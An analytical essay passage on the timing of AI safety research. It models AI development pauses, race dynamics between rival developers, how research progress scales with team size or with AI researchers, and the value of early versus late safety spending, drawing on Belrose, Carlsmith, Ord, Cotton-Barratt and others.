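The case for pausing early is stronger if AI is already dangerous before the danger date. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in the 18-month takeoff described earlier, with much of the capability research budget going to safety during the pause. Starting at once cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15% and is the best option, even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff. Waiting until month nine is better only if half of the early knowledge also becomes useless as AI advances, and then by about three percentage points. A threefold rise in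 productivity is far smaller than ten yearly doublings, and a late pause in Gan's model cannot undo the danger people have already faced.

### Safety research during a pause

Belrose (2023) argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause would damage the research it is supposed to help. Researchers make complex systems safe by testing them, correcting faults and testing again. A pause would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. Alignment and capability research are also hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, made language models better behaved and more useful.

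Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a kind of natural experiment. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, so they worked mostly on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. She thinks this achieved very little and spread misleading ideas, and she expects a pause to bring another such "winter".

The comparison has limits. During a pause, researchers would still have all the existing models, which researchers in 2019 did not have. A pause today would also leave them with models much better than GPT-4. If safety depends on a rare insight, the poor results are weak evidence about method, because most short searches would fail whatever method people used. Critics of the essay add that training a chatbot to behave well may not be progress on the problem that matters, which is what a much more capable system would try to do.

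Her argument is easier to assess as a claim about λ, the arrival rate of safety breakthroughs. With m at 2.5% and a 50% chance that an immediate launch goes well, a contingent pause loses all its value if it halves λ. With Carlsmith's 0.75%, λ could fall by 85% before the pause became worthless, and with his 0.1%, by 98%. The objection that a pause would slow research is therefore serious for people who give great weight to deaths during the delay, but weak for people who care mostly about humanity's long-run survival.

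Belrose's objection about hardware applies in either case. Most proposals would stop training but let chips keep improving, and chip performance at a given price doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Developers would gain all the accumulated improvement at once when the pause ended. In the shared case, effective compute doubles every year, and better chips would supply 0.4 of a doubling during a one-year pause. The pause would therefore delay the danger date by 0.6 years instead of a full year, and the gain would fall from 3.0 points to 1.8.

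Belrose worries even more that the jump itself would be dangerous, because people would have little time to find and fix faults in the suddenly stronger systems. After one year of hardware progress, the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computing power, a modest jump. After ten years, it buys 16 times as much. The objection is therefore strongest against the long pauses that waiting for a breakthrough may require. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubts that politicians would manage it well.

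### How long a pause could hold

Carlsmith accepts many of these problems but still favours building the ability to slow down. He argues that if humanity can survive some realistic cases only by restraining AI, then refusing ever to restrain it amounts to a plan to die in those cases. In an ideal world, he would expect restraint to last several years. He calculates from the two background rates above that another year of restraint is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

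That last judgment fits steady progress with diminishing returns, but not a memoryless search for a single breakthrough.

Carlsmith also thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause that solves the problem before the race resumes. He prefers standing conditions, under which developers may build each new generation of AI only after showing that it is safe enough. This amounts to a series of pauses, some of which might last no time at all. The approach partly answers Belrose, since researchers would get stronger models to study whenever developers met the standard.

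The hardest part is applying such conditions between rival countries. Within one country, a regulator can inspect a company's plans and keep them secret. An international body would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted with their most valuable technical secrets. A leak could help a rival's hidden project and shorten how long a pause could last.

Better algorithms also limit that time. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by leaving less compute for experiments, but AI that helps with research might speed it up. Carlsmith thinks an agreement focused on compute could hold for at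 least a few years, but has serious doubts that it could hold for decades.

The formula for false breakthroughs can represent a pause that may collapse. If c is the yearly chance of collapse and s′ is the chance that the launch that follows goes well, the chance of a good outcome is

(λ + c × s′) / (λ + c + m)

Suppose c is 0.2, so the pause would last five years on average if nothing else ended it. If a launch after the collapse is as safe as one today, the pause raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 54.5%. If the collapse starts a more reckless race and s′ is only 40%, the chance falls to 47%, and launching at once would have been better. The break-even value of s′ is about 44%, so even a modest drop in launch safety after a collapse can cancel the benefit of a few extra years of research, at least when m is as high as 2.5%.

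Enforcing a pause has its own dangers. Belrose thinks a global pause would need institutions so powerful that they could lead to permanent tyranny. Concentration of power is also one of Carlsmith's main concerns, and he worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. But he notes that unrestrained AI development could concentrate power too, and that extra time might help countries strengthen their checks and balances. The models here don't include any of these political effects.

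### Whether rivals would stop

A leading developer can pause alone for as long as its lead lasts, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes the leader is six months ahead and its rival needs about 12 months to catch up once the leader stops. A pause of that length adds at most about 3 points in the shared case. A much longer pause requires rivals to stop as well.

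People often describe this race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, humanity faces a 50% risk of extinction if your country rushes ahead alone and 60% if its rival does, but only 10% if neither rushes.

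Suppose that a future led by your country is worth 1 to you, one led by its rival 0.5, a mixed one 0.75 and extinction 0. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 and rushing is worth 0.5. If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.2 and rushing too is worth 0.35, assuming that each side is equally likely to finish first. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and expecting a rival to rush can lead both sides to rush. Carlsmith adds that this reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, since that side will rush regardless.

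Restraint also depends on how quickly each side can see what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger ends only when both firms have stopped permanently. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither advances beyond a definite ceiling. With a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, the firms can end up in an equilibrium where neither ever stops and disaster is certain. This is the worst equilibrium, and others in which both firms stop remain possible.

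They work out the limit for one example, in which racing causes a disaster after one unit of time on average. Endless racing can sustain itself only if detection takes more than 15 units on average. The limit is this generous because greater danger lowers the value of racing on, which makes cooperation easier. At 0.6 disasters per unit of time, their formula lowers the limit to 7 units. When detection is fast, both firms stop soon after the ceiling, though each still hopes that the other will stop first.

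Faster detection can also do harm if the firms don't trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8% chance of being rational and will otherwise never stop. With an average detection time above about 2.3 units, rational firms can still agree to stop together. Between 2.3 and 0.56 units, every equilibrium is an endless race, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Below 0.56 units, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will follow quickly.

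Permanent stopping is a poor description of a pause. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, lets firms pause and resume. Safety advances at a fixed speed, and disaster can strike only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Firms do at least as well by all slowing to the speed of safety as by all racing if the danger from racing is at least as large as the profit growth they give up. If racing would raise profits by 20% a year and safety moves at half the maximum speed of capability growth, the danger must be at least 10% a year.

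Whether firms pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are possible, and at high levels, pacing is stable while permanent racing is not. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but a race remains possible even when safety moves almost as fast as capability. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a large lead inside its own laboratory before its rival can respond. Firms in the model also know when safety will catch up, whereas partners in a pause that waits for a random breakthrough would have to keep trusting each other without knowing for how long.

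*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well compete for the prize.

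In this model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Limiting each firm's resources, for instance by restricting access to computing power, always delays AGI on average. But if there are only a few firms, the limits can also make AGI more dangerous when it arrives, because each firm has less to spend on safety.

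## What larger research teams are worth

A field that can't get more years before the danger date may be able to get more researchers. How well people can replace time depends on how the arrival rate, λ, grows with the number of researchers, n. Economists often assume that

λ = a × n^β

where a is a constant and β measures how much of an extra researcher's work adds to what others are already doing. With β = 1, Loury's addition rule holds and doubling the team doubles the rate. With β = 0.5, the team has to quadruple to double the rate, and with β = 0, extra people make no difference.

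In the single-breakthrough model, the chance of success by the danger date becomes

P = 1 − e^(−a × n^β × T)

so multiplying the team by x has the same effect as multiplying the time available by x^β. The table applies this to the shared case, where the present team has a 39% chance.

| β | Success with twice the team | Extra years that would do as much | Success with ten times the team | Team growth that matches ten extra years |
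|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10 | 99% | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 57% | 6.8 | 94% | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 51% | 4.1 | 79% | 4 times |
| 0.2 | 44% | 1.5 | 55% | 32 times |

Unlike extra years, extra researchers don't delay AI's benefits. They also make waiting more attractive. If doubling the team raises λ to 0.1, a contingent pause with a 2.5% background loss rate gives an 80% chance of a good launch instead of 67%, and lasts eight years on average instead of 13.

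### Many steps and serial time

If several insights must come in order, a larger team speeds up every step. The next table shows the chance of finishing by year ten, with the present team's average total wait held at 20 years.

| Team | One step | Four steps | Sixteen steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present size | 39% | 14% | 0.8% |
| Doubled, β = 0.5 | 51% | 31% | 11% |
| Doubled, β = 1 | 63% | 57% | 53% |

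With β = 1, doubling the team helps most when many small steps remain. Luck matters little over a long sequence of steps, and doubling the pace moves the average finish from year 20 to year 10. With β = 0.5, the average finish moves only to year 14, which is still too late, so doubling the team helps slightly less with sixteen steps left than with a single breakthrough left. When many steps remain, a large expansion of the team helps much more than a modest one.

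When research includes serial time, adding people is no longer equivalent to adding years, even with β = 1. The next table combines the minimum durations used earlier with a random wait with λ = 0.05.

| Minimum duration | Present team, year 10 | Doubled team, year 10 | Present team, year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 39% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 years | 22% | 39% | 53% |
| 8 years | 10% | 18% | 45% |
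| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 39% |

In the last row, no amount of hiring helps, while ten more years give the original 39% chance.

### What sets β

A factory owner who doubles all the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods. Trammell points out that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the output, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can do different useful work and combine the results. Economists call the loss from overlapping work "stepping on toes".

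That loss looks large in the economy as a whole. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined published estimates of the returns to research inputs and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tend to be higher when studies measure inputs by labour, which is closer to team size. These studies usually measure output by patents or productivity (*Estimating Idea Production*, 2024), and neither measures rare insights well. Newcomers to safety research may also be less likely to repeat somebody's work, because the field is small.

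*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of three quarters and explains that the true value is hard to estimate, because when a growing field makes less progress per person, its researchers could be getting in each other's way or the remaining ideas could be harder to find. The more of the slowdown crowding explains, the less needs to be explained by harder ideas. If progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, ideas need not have become harder to find at all.

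Crowding can occur even without duplicated work. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, model researchers who each act at random moments, once per unit of time on average. Anyone who already knows as much as the best-informed colleague makes a new advance, while anyone who is behind spends the turn catching up. The field then advances at a rate of about

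√(2n/π)

which corresponds to β = 0.5. A hundred researchers make about eight advances per unit of time, and four hundred make about 16. The other turns, more than nine in ten, go on learning what colleagues have found.

In the worst case that Nunn and colleagues consider, researchers don't know who is ahead, so they divide their time between new work and copying randomly chosen colleagues. By their formula, a community of any size then progresses less than 1.45 times as fast as a lone researcher who spends all their time on new work, even with the best division of time. Good surveys, clear papers and a shared sense of which results matter could therefore raise β considerably.

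A power law puts no limit on what hiring can achieve. Trammell argues that, at any given time, a field can use only as many researchers as existing tools for dividing and coordinating work allow. If that limit is four times the present team and β is 0.5, the chance of success by year ten can't exceed 63%, whatever the budget. Better tools would raise the limit, but developing them also takes research.

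### Ten approaches or one approach ten times

Suppose ten teams each have a 5% chance of solving safety before the danger date. If their approaches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If they all depend on the same idea, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 5%. The average number of successful teams is one half in both cases, but with a shared idea the successes all come together, and only one is needed.

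Real fields fall somewhere in between. Let c be the probability that all ten teams turn out to depend on the same idea, and suppose that otherwise they are independent. The chance of success is then

c × 5% + (1 − c) × 40%

or about 23% when c is one half. In such a field, a team with a really different approach can be worth more than several teams that join an existing one.

Even teams with very different approaches face the same problem, as in Wu's model. Their results are therefore correlated through its difficulty, whatever approaches they choose. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, giving every team a 9% chance of success, or hard, giving every team a 1% chance. Each team's chance still averages 5%, but ten teams have a 35% chance of at least one success, compared with 40% if their results were independent.

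Variety matters less if safety improves steadily. Suppose ten teams each have an even chance of finishing a different monitoring tool. The field gets five tools on average, whether the teams succeed independently or all succeed or fail together. Duplication would still waste effort, but a manager can prevent much of it by assigning each team a different known fault, which is much harder to do with insights nobody has had yet.

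*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) uses a toy example to show that sharing information can reduce variety. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize. Eight searchers each receive a clue that names the right box 20% of the time, and each may open one box.

| How the searchers choose | Chance that somebody finds the prize |
|---|---|
| All open the box that the pooled clues favour most | 38% |
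| A coordinator ignores the clues and assigns eight different boxes | 50% |
| Each follows their own clue | 83% |
| A coordinator pools the clues and assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 86% |

Pooling clues makes the group's best single guess nearly twice as likely to be right, but the group does badly if everybody acts on that guess. If just one searcher abandons a private clue for the group's favourite, the group's chance of success falls by about four percentage points. A research field would make the same mistake if it moved everyone onto the agenda it agreed was most promising. The danger is greatest when evidence is sparse, because the favourite is almost always right when clues are strong and plentiful.

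The way rewards are shared also affects the success rate. If the searchers know all the clues and those who find the prize share it equally, they spread out somewhat and succeed 60% of the time. Nakajima shows that a prize paid only to a searcher who finds it alone can sustain the 86% success rate achieved with a coordinator. A funder could imitate this by paying more for work that nobody else is doing.

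Military planners faced a similar choice. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that the US Air Force had the clearest reason to develop competing designs when it wanted a large advance, didn't know which design was best and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. The first two conditions fit safety research well if it depends on a rare insight, but it is less clear whether researchers can test safety ideas cheaply.

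### Whether alignment researchers add up

Some alignment researchers complain that people in their field don't "stack", meaning that a newcomer rarely speeds up anybody else's work. On this view, the range of possible approaches is huge, few people have an intuition that could guide them towards a solution, and each newcomer who does tends to head in a new direction. In the extreme version, every such person would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along their own path, so a hundred of them would finish no sooner than the first would have alone.

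This conclusion depends on every path taking the same time. Suppose instead that each path takes at least five years plus a random wait averaging 25, so the average is still 30 years. One person then has an 18% chance of success by year ten, while ten people on independent paths have an 86% chance. Serial time is still a concern because nobody can finish before year five, but adding people can greatly improve the field's chances even if they don't help each other.

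Others reply that most research directions will probably fail and that nobody can tell which ones until someone tries them. This is an argument for exploring widely at first and concentrating on the best approaches later.

If a larger team produces more ideas and only the best one matters, the benefit depends on the tail of the distribution of idea quality. If quality follows a bell curve, going from 10 ideas to 100 raises the expected best from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the distribution has a heavy tail, most ideas are nearly worthless and a few are enormously valuable, so the expected best grows much faster. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, having ten times as many ideas raises the expected value of the best one about eightfold.

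If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, better researchers can be worth far more than additional ones. When a breakthrough requires an idea four standard deviations above average, raising the average by one standard deviation helps as much as having about 43 times as many ideas. The actual distribution for safety research is unknown.

Some researchers think newcomers should strengthen existing approaches and persuade AI developers to use them, especially if little time remains. This makes sense if a workable solution already exists and the main problem is adoption. One worry is that newcomers often feel they must fit into somebody else's agenda to get funding, in which case the field could grow without gaining much variety.

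Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argues for many small groups because the existing teams may not have enough time for work that must be done in sequence, and because a field without an established framework needs more plans, with "failure modes" as uncorrelated as possible. He also thinks organisations should stay small, because growing beyond what their research managers can handle dilutes their vision.

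If β is 0.5 within an organisation and independent organisations' rates add, one organisation of 100 people has the shared 39% chance. Ten organisations of ten people have a combined rate √10 times as high, which gives a 79% chance. By the same logic, 100 people working alone would do better still, which is doubtful because people in small teams can teach each other and catch mistakes. The calculation also assumes there are ten separate directions worth pursuing and ten people able to lead them.

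Kidd thinks good research leads are the main shortage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shrank partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. MIRI hired five people immediately after one new researcher joined, despite a long hiring freeze. Engineers and other contributors are easier to find and can speed up an existing project, while a new lead can start a new one. Kidd recommends training leads through mentoring, as long as they learn their mentors' ideas without deferring to them. If he is right, n in the formula should count independent research programmes more than people.

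### When the new researchers are AI systems

AI could enlarge the field much faster than hiring can. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran AI researchers for about $4 an hour each and paid human researchers $150. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that when a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, the best number of trials rises as each trial gets cheaper. Copies of an AI system can also share code and experiment logs without needing years of education, so Trammell expects a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together.

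A large enough team could make up for a low β. Even if β is only 0.2, a team a thousand times as large has about four times the arrival rate, which raises the chance of success by year ten to 86%. But this assumes that the power law holds at that size, and adding copies with the same blind spots might stop raising the rate much earlier. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

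Several studies have found that language models tend to make the same mistakes:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models, including GPT-4o, on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. In one test, pooling 15 models didn't reduce their bias at all, whereas independent errors would have cut it almost fourfold.
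- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

We can see what such correlations could mean for research by using them as values of c in the example of the ten teams. With c at 0.2, ten researchers have a 33% chance of success, and an unlimited number have 81%. With c at 0.77, ten have a 13% chance, and even an unlimited number have only 27%. These figures are only illustrative, since errors in forecasts may be more alike than research ideas. However, *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports that AI-generated ideas also cluster in narrow regions and that adding more agents may not fix this.

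Trammell proposes measuring the limits directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Some experiments have already come close. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had agents compete in 30 machine-learning contests. After 24 hours, one agent ranked on average at the 57th percentile of human entrants, four at the 71st and eight at the 72nd. Eight agents working without sharing results levelled off at about the same rank as one.

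Other results depend more on the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, but progress usually slowed as their sessions grew longer. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the two smallest teams of agents beat the usual team of nine on one task. How much extra agents helped there depended partly on how many distinct research directions were useful.

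Sharing can therefore help, but too much seems to lose the benefit of independent attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to use 100 copies of the same model. When the copies worked alone, the first 50 achieved at least 81% of the total gain. Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 copies working alone on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested one.

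Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the expected best of N independent attempts whose scores follow a bell curve:

expected best ≈ µ + σ × √(2 ln N)

Here µ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. Sharing discoveries among agents raises µ, while running separate teams provides more attempts. Collaboration helped most where individual agents rarely succeeded. On a task that required formalising a difficult mathematical proof, the best of 100 lone agents scored 19 points out of 100, and the best of ten teams scored 55.

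All these experiments used tasks that a computer could score. Such tasks suit steady safety work, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the breadth of their AI researchers' ideas and progress on measurable alignment failures. But a safety breakthrough may have no automatic test, so a large number of attempts could overwhelm the people who have to recognise the right one. Shared blind spots would also matter more for a breakthrough, since current models may be unlikely to have the missing insight. β could therefore be high for fixing known faults and low for finding a new idea. Trammell thinks this may change, because developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones.

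Faster AI researchers would shorten the minimum duration of the work, which extra copies can't do. In the case with an eight-year minimum, doubling the team raises the chance of success from 10% to 18%. Doubling the speed of all the work also halves the minimum, and raises the chance to 45%. The gain from speed would be smaller if some experiments couldn't run faster.

The same systems can also do capability research, which brings the danger date closer. If AI doubled the rate of safety breakthroughs, λ, but also made capability grow three times as fast from now on, the chance of success in the shared case would fall from 39% to 28%.

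## What early investment is worth

In the basic model, a funder who can pay for a fixed amount of safety research before the danger date is equally likely to succeed whether the money is spent early or late. This is true even though success depends on luck, which might seem to favor starting early.

Measure effort so that the present team counts as 1, and suppose that the arrival rate is proportional to effort. In a short time dt, a team of size u fails to make the breakthrough with probability 1 − 0.05 × u × dt. Multiplying these probabilities for every moment before the danger date leaves a result that depends only on the total effort, U:

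P = 1 − e^(−0.05 × U)

The present team has a 39% chance of success if it works for ten years. A team twice as large that works for five years and then disbands has the same chance, as does a team ten times as large that works only in year ten. In the same way, ten rolls of a die are equally likely to produce a six whether they come once a year or all on the last day. If work stops as soon as somebody succeeds, each plan also uses the same amount of work on average, equal to 7.9 years of the present team's work.

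The result also holds when several insights must come in order. Each step has a constant arrival rate per unit of effort, and doubling the team doubles the effort spent each year. The chance of finishing therefore depends only on the total effort spent by the danger date. Four equal steps have a 14% chance of being finished after ten years' worth of effort, however people schedule it. The schedule still doesn't matter if the steps differ in difficulty or if nobody knows the arrival rate.

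The fixed-stock version of the steady view is neutral about timing too, since all that matters is whether researchers complete the stock in time. Neither luck nor steady progress is by itself a reason to start early. Timing matters only if the same work is more useful at one time than at another.

### When timing matters

An adoption lag makes the timing of effort matter. If a solution takes three years to build into AI systems, effort in the last three years is wasted, and the chance of success falls from 39% to 30%. Moving that effort into the first seven years brings the chance back to 39%.

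Work that has to be done in sequence also favours an early start. If eight of the ten years must go to theory before anyone can search for the insight, a two-year delay leaves no time for the search. But only the theory has to start early. Funders could hold the money for the search until year eight and then pay for a team five times the present size, which would fit ten years' worth of search at the present rate into the two years left.

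That plan works only if adding people to a team doesn't make each person less productive. If it does, it is best to spread the work evenly over time. For example, if quadrupling the team only doubles the arrival rate (β = 0.5), a team twice the size working for half the time does only 71% as much search as the original team working for the full time. This counts against rushing at the start, and also against waiting, because a late start leaves fewer years for the work.

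Accumulated knowledge is a more direct reason to start work early. In the extreme case described at the start, the arrival rate depends only on what researchers have already learned, so work done today raises the chance of success in every later year.

The table compares three ways to spend the same ten years' worth of effort before a danger date in year ten. In the last column, the average wait for a team of constant size is still 20 years.

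| When the work happens | Basic model | Solution takes 3 years to build in | Diminishing returns, β = 0.5 | Only accumulated knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 39% | 30% | 39% | 18% |
| All in the first five years | 39% | 39% | 30% | 26% |
| All in the last five years | 39% | 18% | 30% | 9% |

When diminishing returns and a three-year building period both apply, the best plan is to spread the work evenly over the first seven years, which gives a 34% chance.

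Better tools and clearer problems are reasons to wait. If research becomes 10% more productive every year, a year of work in year ten achieves as much as 2.6 years of work today. In the earlier example where the arrival rate doubles every year, half of the decade's search happens in the last year. Funders can also earn interest while they wait. At 3% a year after inflation, money saved for ten years buys about a third more research, as long as researchers' pay rises no faster than prices. But waiting for better tools makes sense only if somebody else will build them. Otherwise, safety researchers need to start building them early.

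### Learning from early failure

Early work also shows sooner whether a problem is hard, which matters if people can still change their plans. Suppose an international pause takes five years to negotiate. If researchers do all their work in the first five years, they have a 39% chance of solving the problem, in which case nobody needs the pause. If they do it in the last five, governments must start negotiating before the work begins.

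When the arrival rate is unknown, early failure also helps estimate how long the pause would need to be. In the earlier example, where the rate is equally likely to be 0.09 or 0.01, the present team initially needs about 19 years for an even chance of success. After ten years' worth of failed effort, it needs another 35 years for the same chance, and a 19-year pause would give it only a 38% chance.

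If a launch without a breakthrough has a 50% chance of going well, then under the earlier rule for when to give up, people should keep waiting if the background loss rate is 0.1% a year. If the rate is 2.5% a year, they should wait only about eight more years.

### Ord's five effects

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord describes five effects that make an hour of work more valuable at one time than at another. One favours later work and the other four favour earlier work.

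Nearsightedness is the effect that favours waiting. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later discover that another risk mattered more, that she worked on the wrong part of AI, or that mainstream researchers would have solved her problem anyway. It is easier to see what would help when a danger is closer. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. In the shared case, a tenfold loss would make ten years of work equivalent to one and cut the chance of success from 39% to 5%.

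Course setting favours early work because a field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it finds out sooner. Self-improvement also favours early work because the benefits last longer. A student gets more use out of a degree at the start of a career than near the end, and an organisation gains more from becoming more efficient or lowering its risk of collapse if it does so early.

Growth can be the strongest reason to start early. If a field grows 20% a year because its members recruit others, adding one person now may mean about 2.5 extra people in five years. But if people join because of news about AI, adding one person now still means only one extra person in five years. Ord also expects recruitment to level off once most of the naturally interested people have joined, and warns that very fast growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

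The fifth effect, serial depth, is the need for serial time discussed earlier. Ord was least certain about this effect. He didn't know how many years ahead such work has to start, and the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should first set the direction, recruit others and build up money, political influence and other flexible resources, which lose less value if priorities change. Most research on specific risks could come later. He thought early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

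A simple calculation shows why this order can be best. Suppose everyone in a field can either do research or recruit, and a full-time recruiter brings in one new person every five years on average. A year of recruiting then leads to more research than a year spent doing research only if more than five years remain. With ten years to go, the field does the most research if everyone recruits for the first five years and does research for the last five. The field grows 2.7-fold and does as much research as the present team would do in 13.6 years, instead of ten, which raises the chance of success from 39% to 49%.

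Ord allowed that some early research is needed to find out whether a risk is real, to make the subject academically respectable and to keep a movement from becoming too abstract. Readers of the copy that the Global Priorities Project shared added that real research attracts people who want to do research, where discussion would attract people who like to talk about it.

One of these readers thought working early is more valuable because fewer people are doing it. Another replied that early researchers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the two effects cancel out. The basic model supports the second reader if the date of the danger is known. But the first reader was thinking of a danger that might arrive in 10 years or in 50, with most of the research happening after year 20. If it arrives in year 10, most of that research will come too late.

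### If the danger comes early

A field that spends five years only recruiting will have done no research if AI becomes dangerous in year 5. When the danger date is uncertain, early work is worth more because it is more likely to finish in time. If the date is equally likely to be year 5 or year 15, ten years' worth of effort has a 39% chance of success if researchers do it all in the first five years, 31% if they spread it over ten, and 20% if they do it all between years 5 and 10.

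Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that extra work on reducing a risk does more good if the danger comes early, because less work will have been done by then. Ord later called this a major additional reason for early research and said the effect could be large.

To estimate its size, Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. He assumed logarithmic returns, so the value of a little extra work is inversely proportional to the total work a problem will receive:

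value of soon-work / value of later-work = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people will do before AI arrives. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave rough estimates, with median ratios of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These estimates made work on the early scenario about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought that scenario much less likely.

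In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work attracts more work. If the total grows exponentially, adding 1% to it today still adds 1% when AI arrives. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whether the deadline is near or far, so the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. By the median estimate, they had done about three times as much on the later scenario, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and noted that swapping one researcher's estimates for another's could reverse the answer.

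The probabilities have changed a lot since then. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. If the soon and later scenarios were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, work on the soon scenario would be 15 times as valuable in the first model and three times as valuable in the second.

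Ord worries that people already working on AI risk may be planning too heavily around such AI arriving soon. His 80% range for its arrival runs from 3 to 100 years. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, but he sees only a one in five chance of such AI arriving within that time. He also lists training students, foundational research and founding new fields as slow work that can still be worthwhile. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said governments should hedge against early AI while also building institutions and technical approaches that may take many years.

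*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, an online post from 2022, combined many of these effects in one model for funders. It recommended spending between 5% and 35% of capital a year on research and influence over AI developers. At the time, funders concerned about AI risk were spending at most about 3%. The highest rate applied when safety was hard and the median date for AGI was 2030. If safety was hard and AGI was further away, the model recommended saving more, because it assumes that small amounts of preparation barely improve the odds of solving a very hard problem.

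The post also modeled a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when funders know that it is coming. The value of their plan rose by 56% when they could spend 20% of their money in the final year, and under the best plan they also spent more in earlier years. The 56% gain depends on last-minute money still being useful. If solutions take three years to build in, a one-year warning comes too late for new research.

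### Safety research during an AI takeoff

The timing of safety research also matters over months. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines how an AI company should use its computing power during the 18-month takeoff described earlier. At full speed, the company gives 50% to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If extra computing power for safety comes from the customers' share, capability still advances on the same dates, so any further gain from rescheduling the safety work must come from its timing.

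Gan limits the total loss to customers to about two months' worth of average service. Within that limit, safety can get a constant 14.8% of computing power, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A plan that gives safety more than a third of computing power at the start, then gradually returns to 5%, lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers. Changing safety's share only once achieves most of that improvement. If safety gets 26% until capability has covered 30% of the distance to the end of the takeoff, and 5% after that, the probability is 52%.

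"Early" covers most of the takeoff here because capability rises slowly at first, reaching the 30% mark at about month 12 under Gan's formula. The gradual plan returns to its 5% minimum at the halfway mark, in about month 15, just before the three months that contain most of the danger at full speed.

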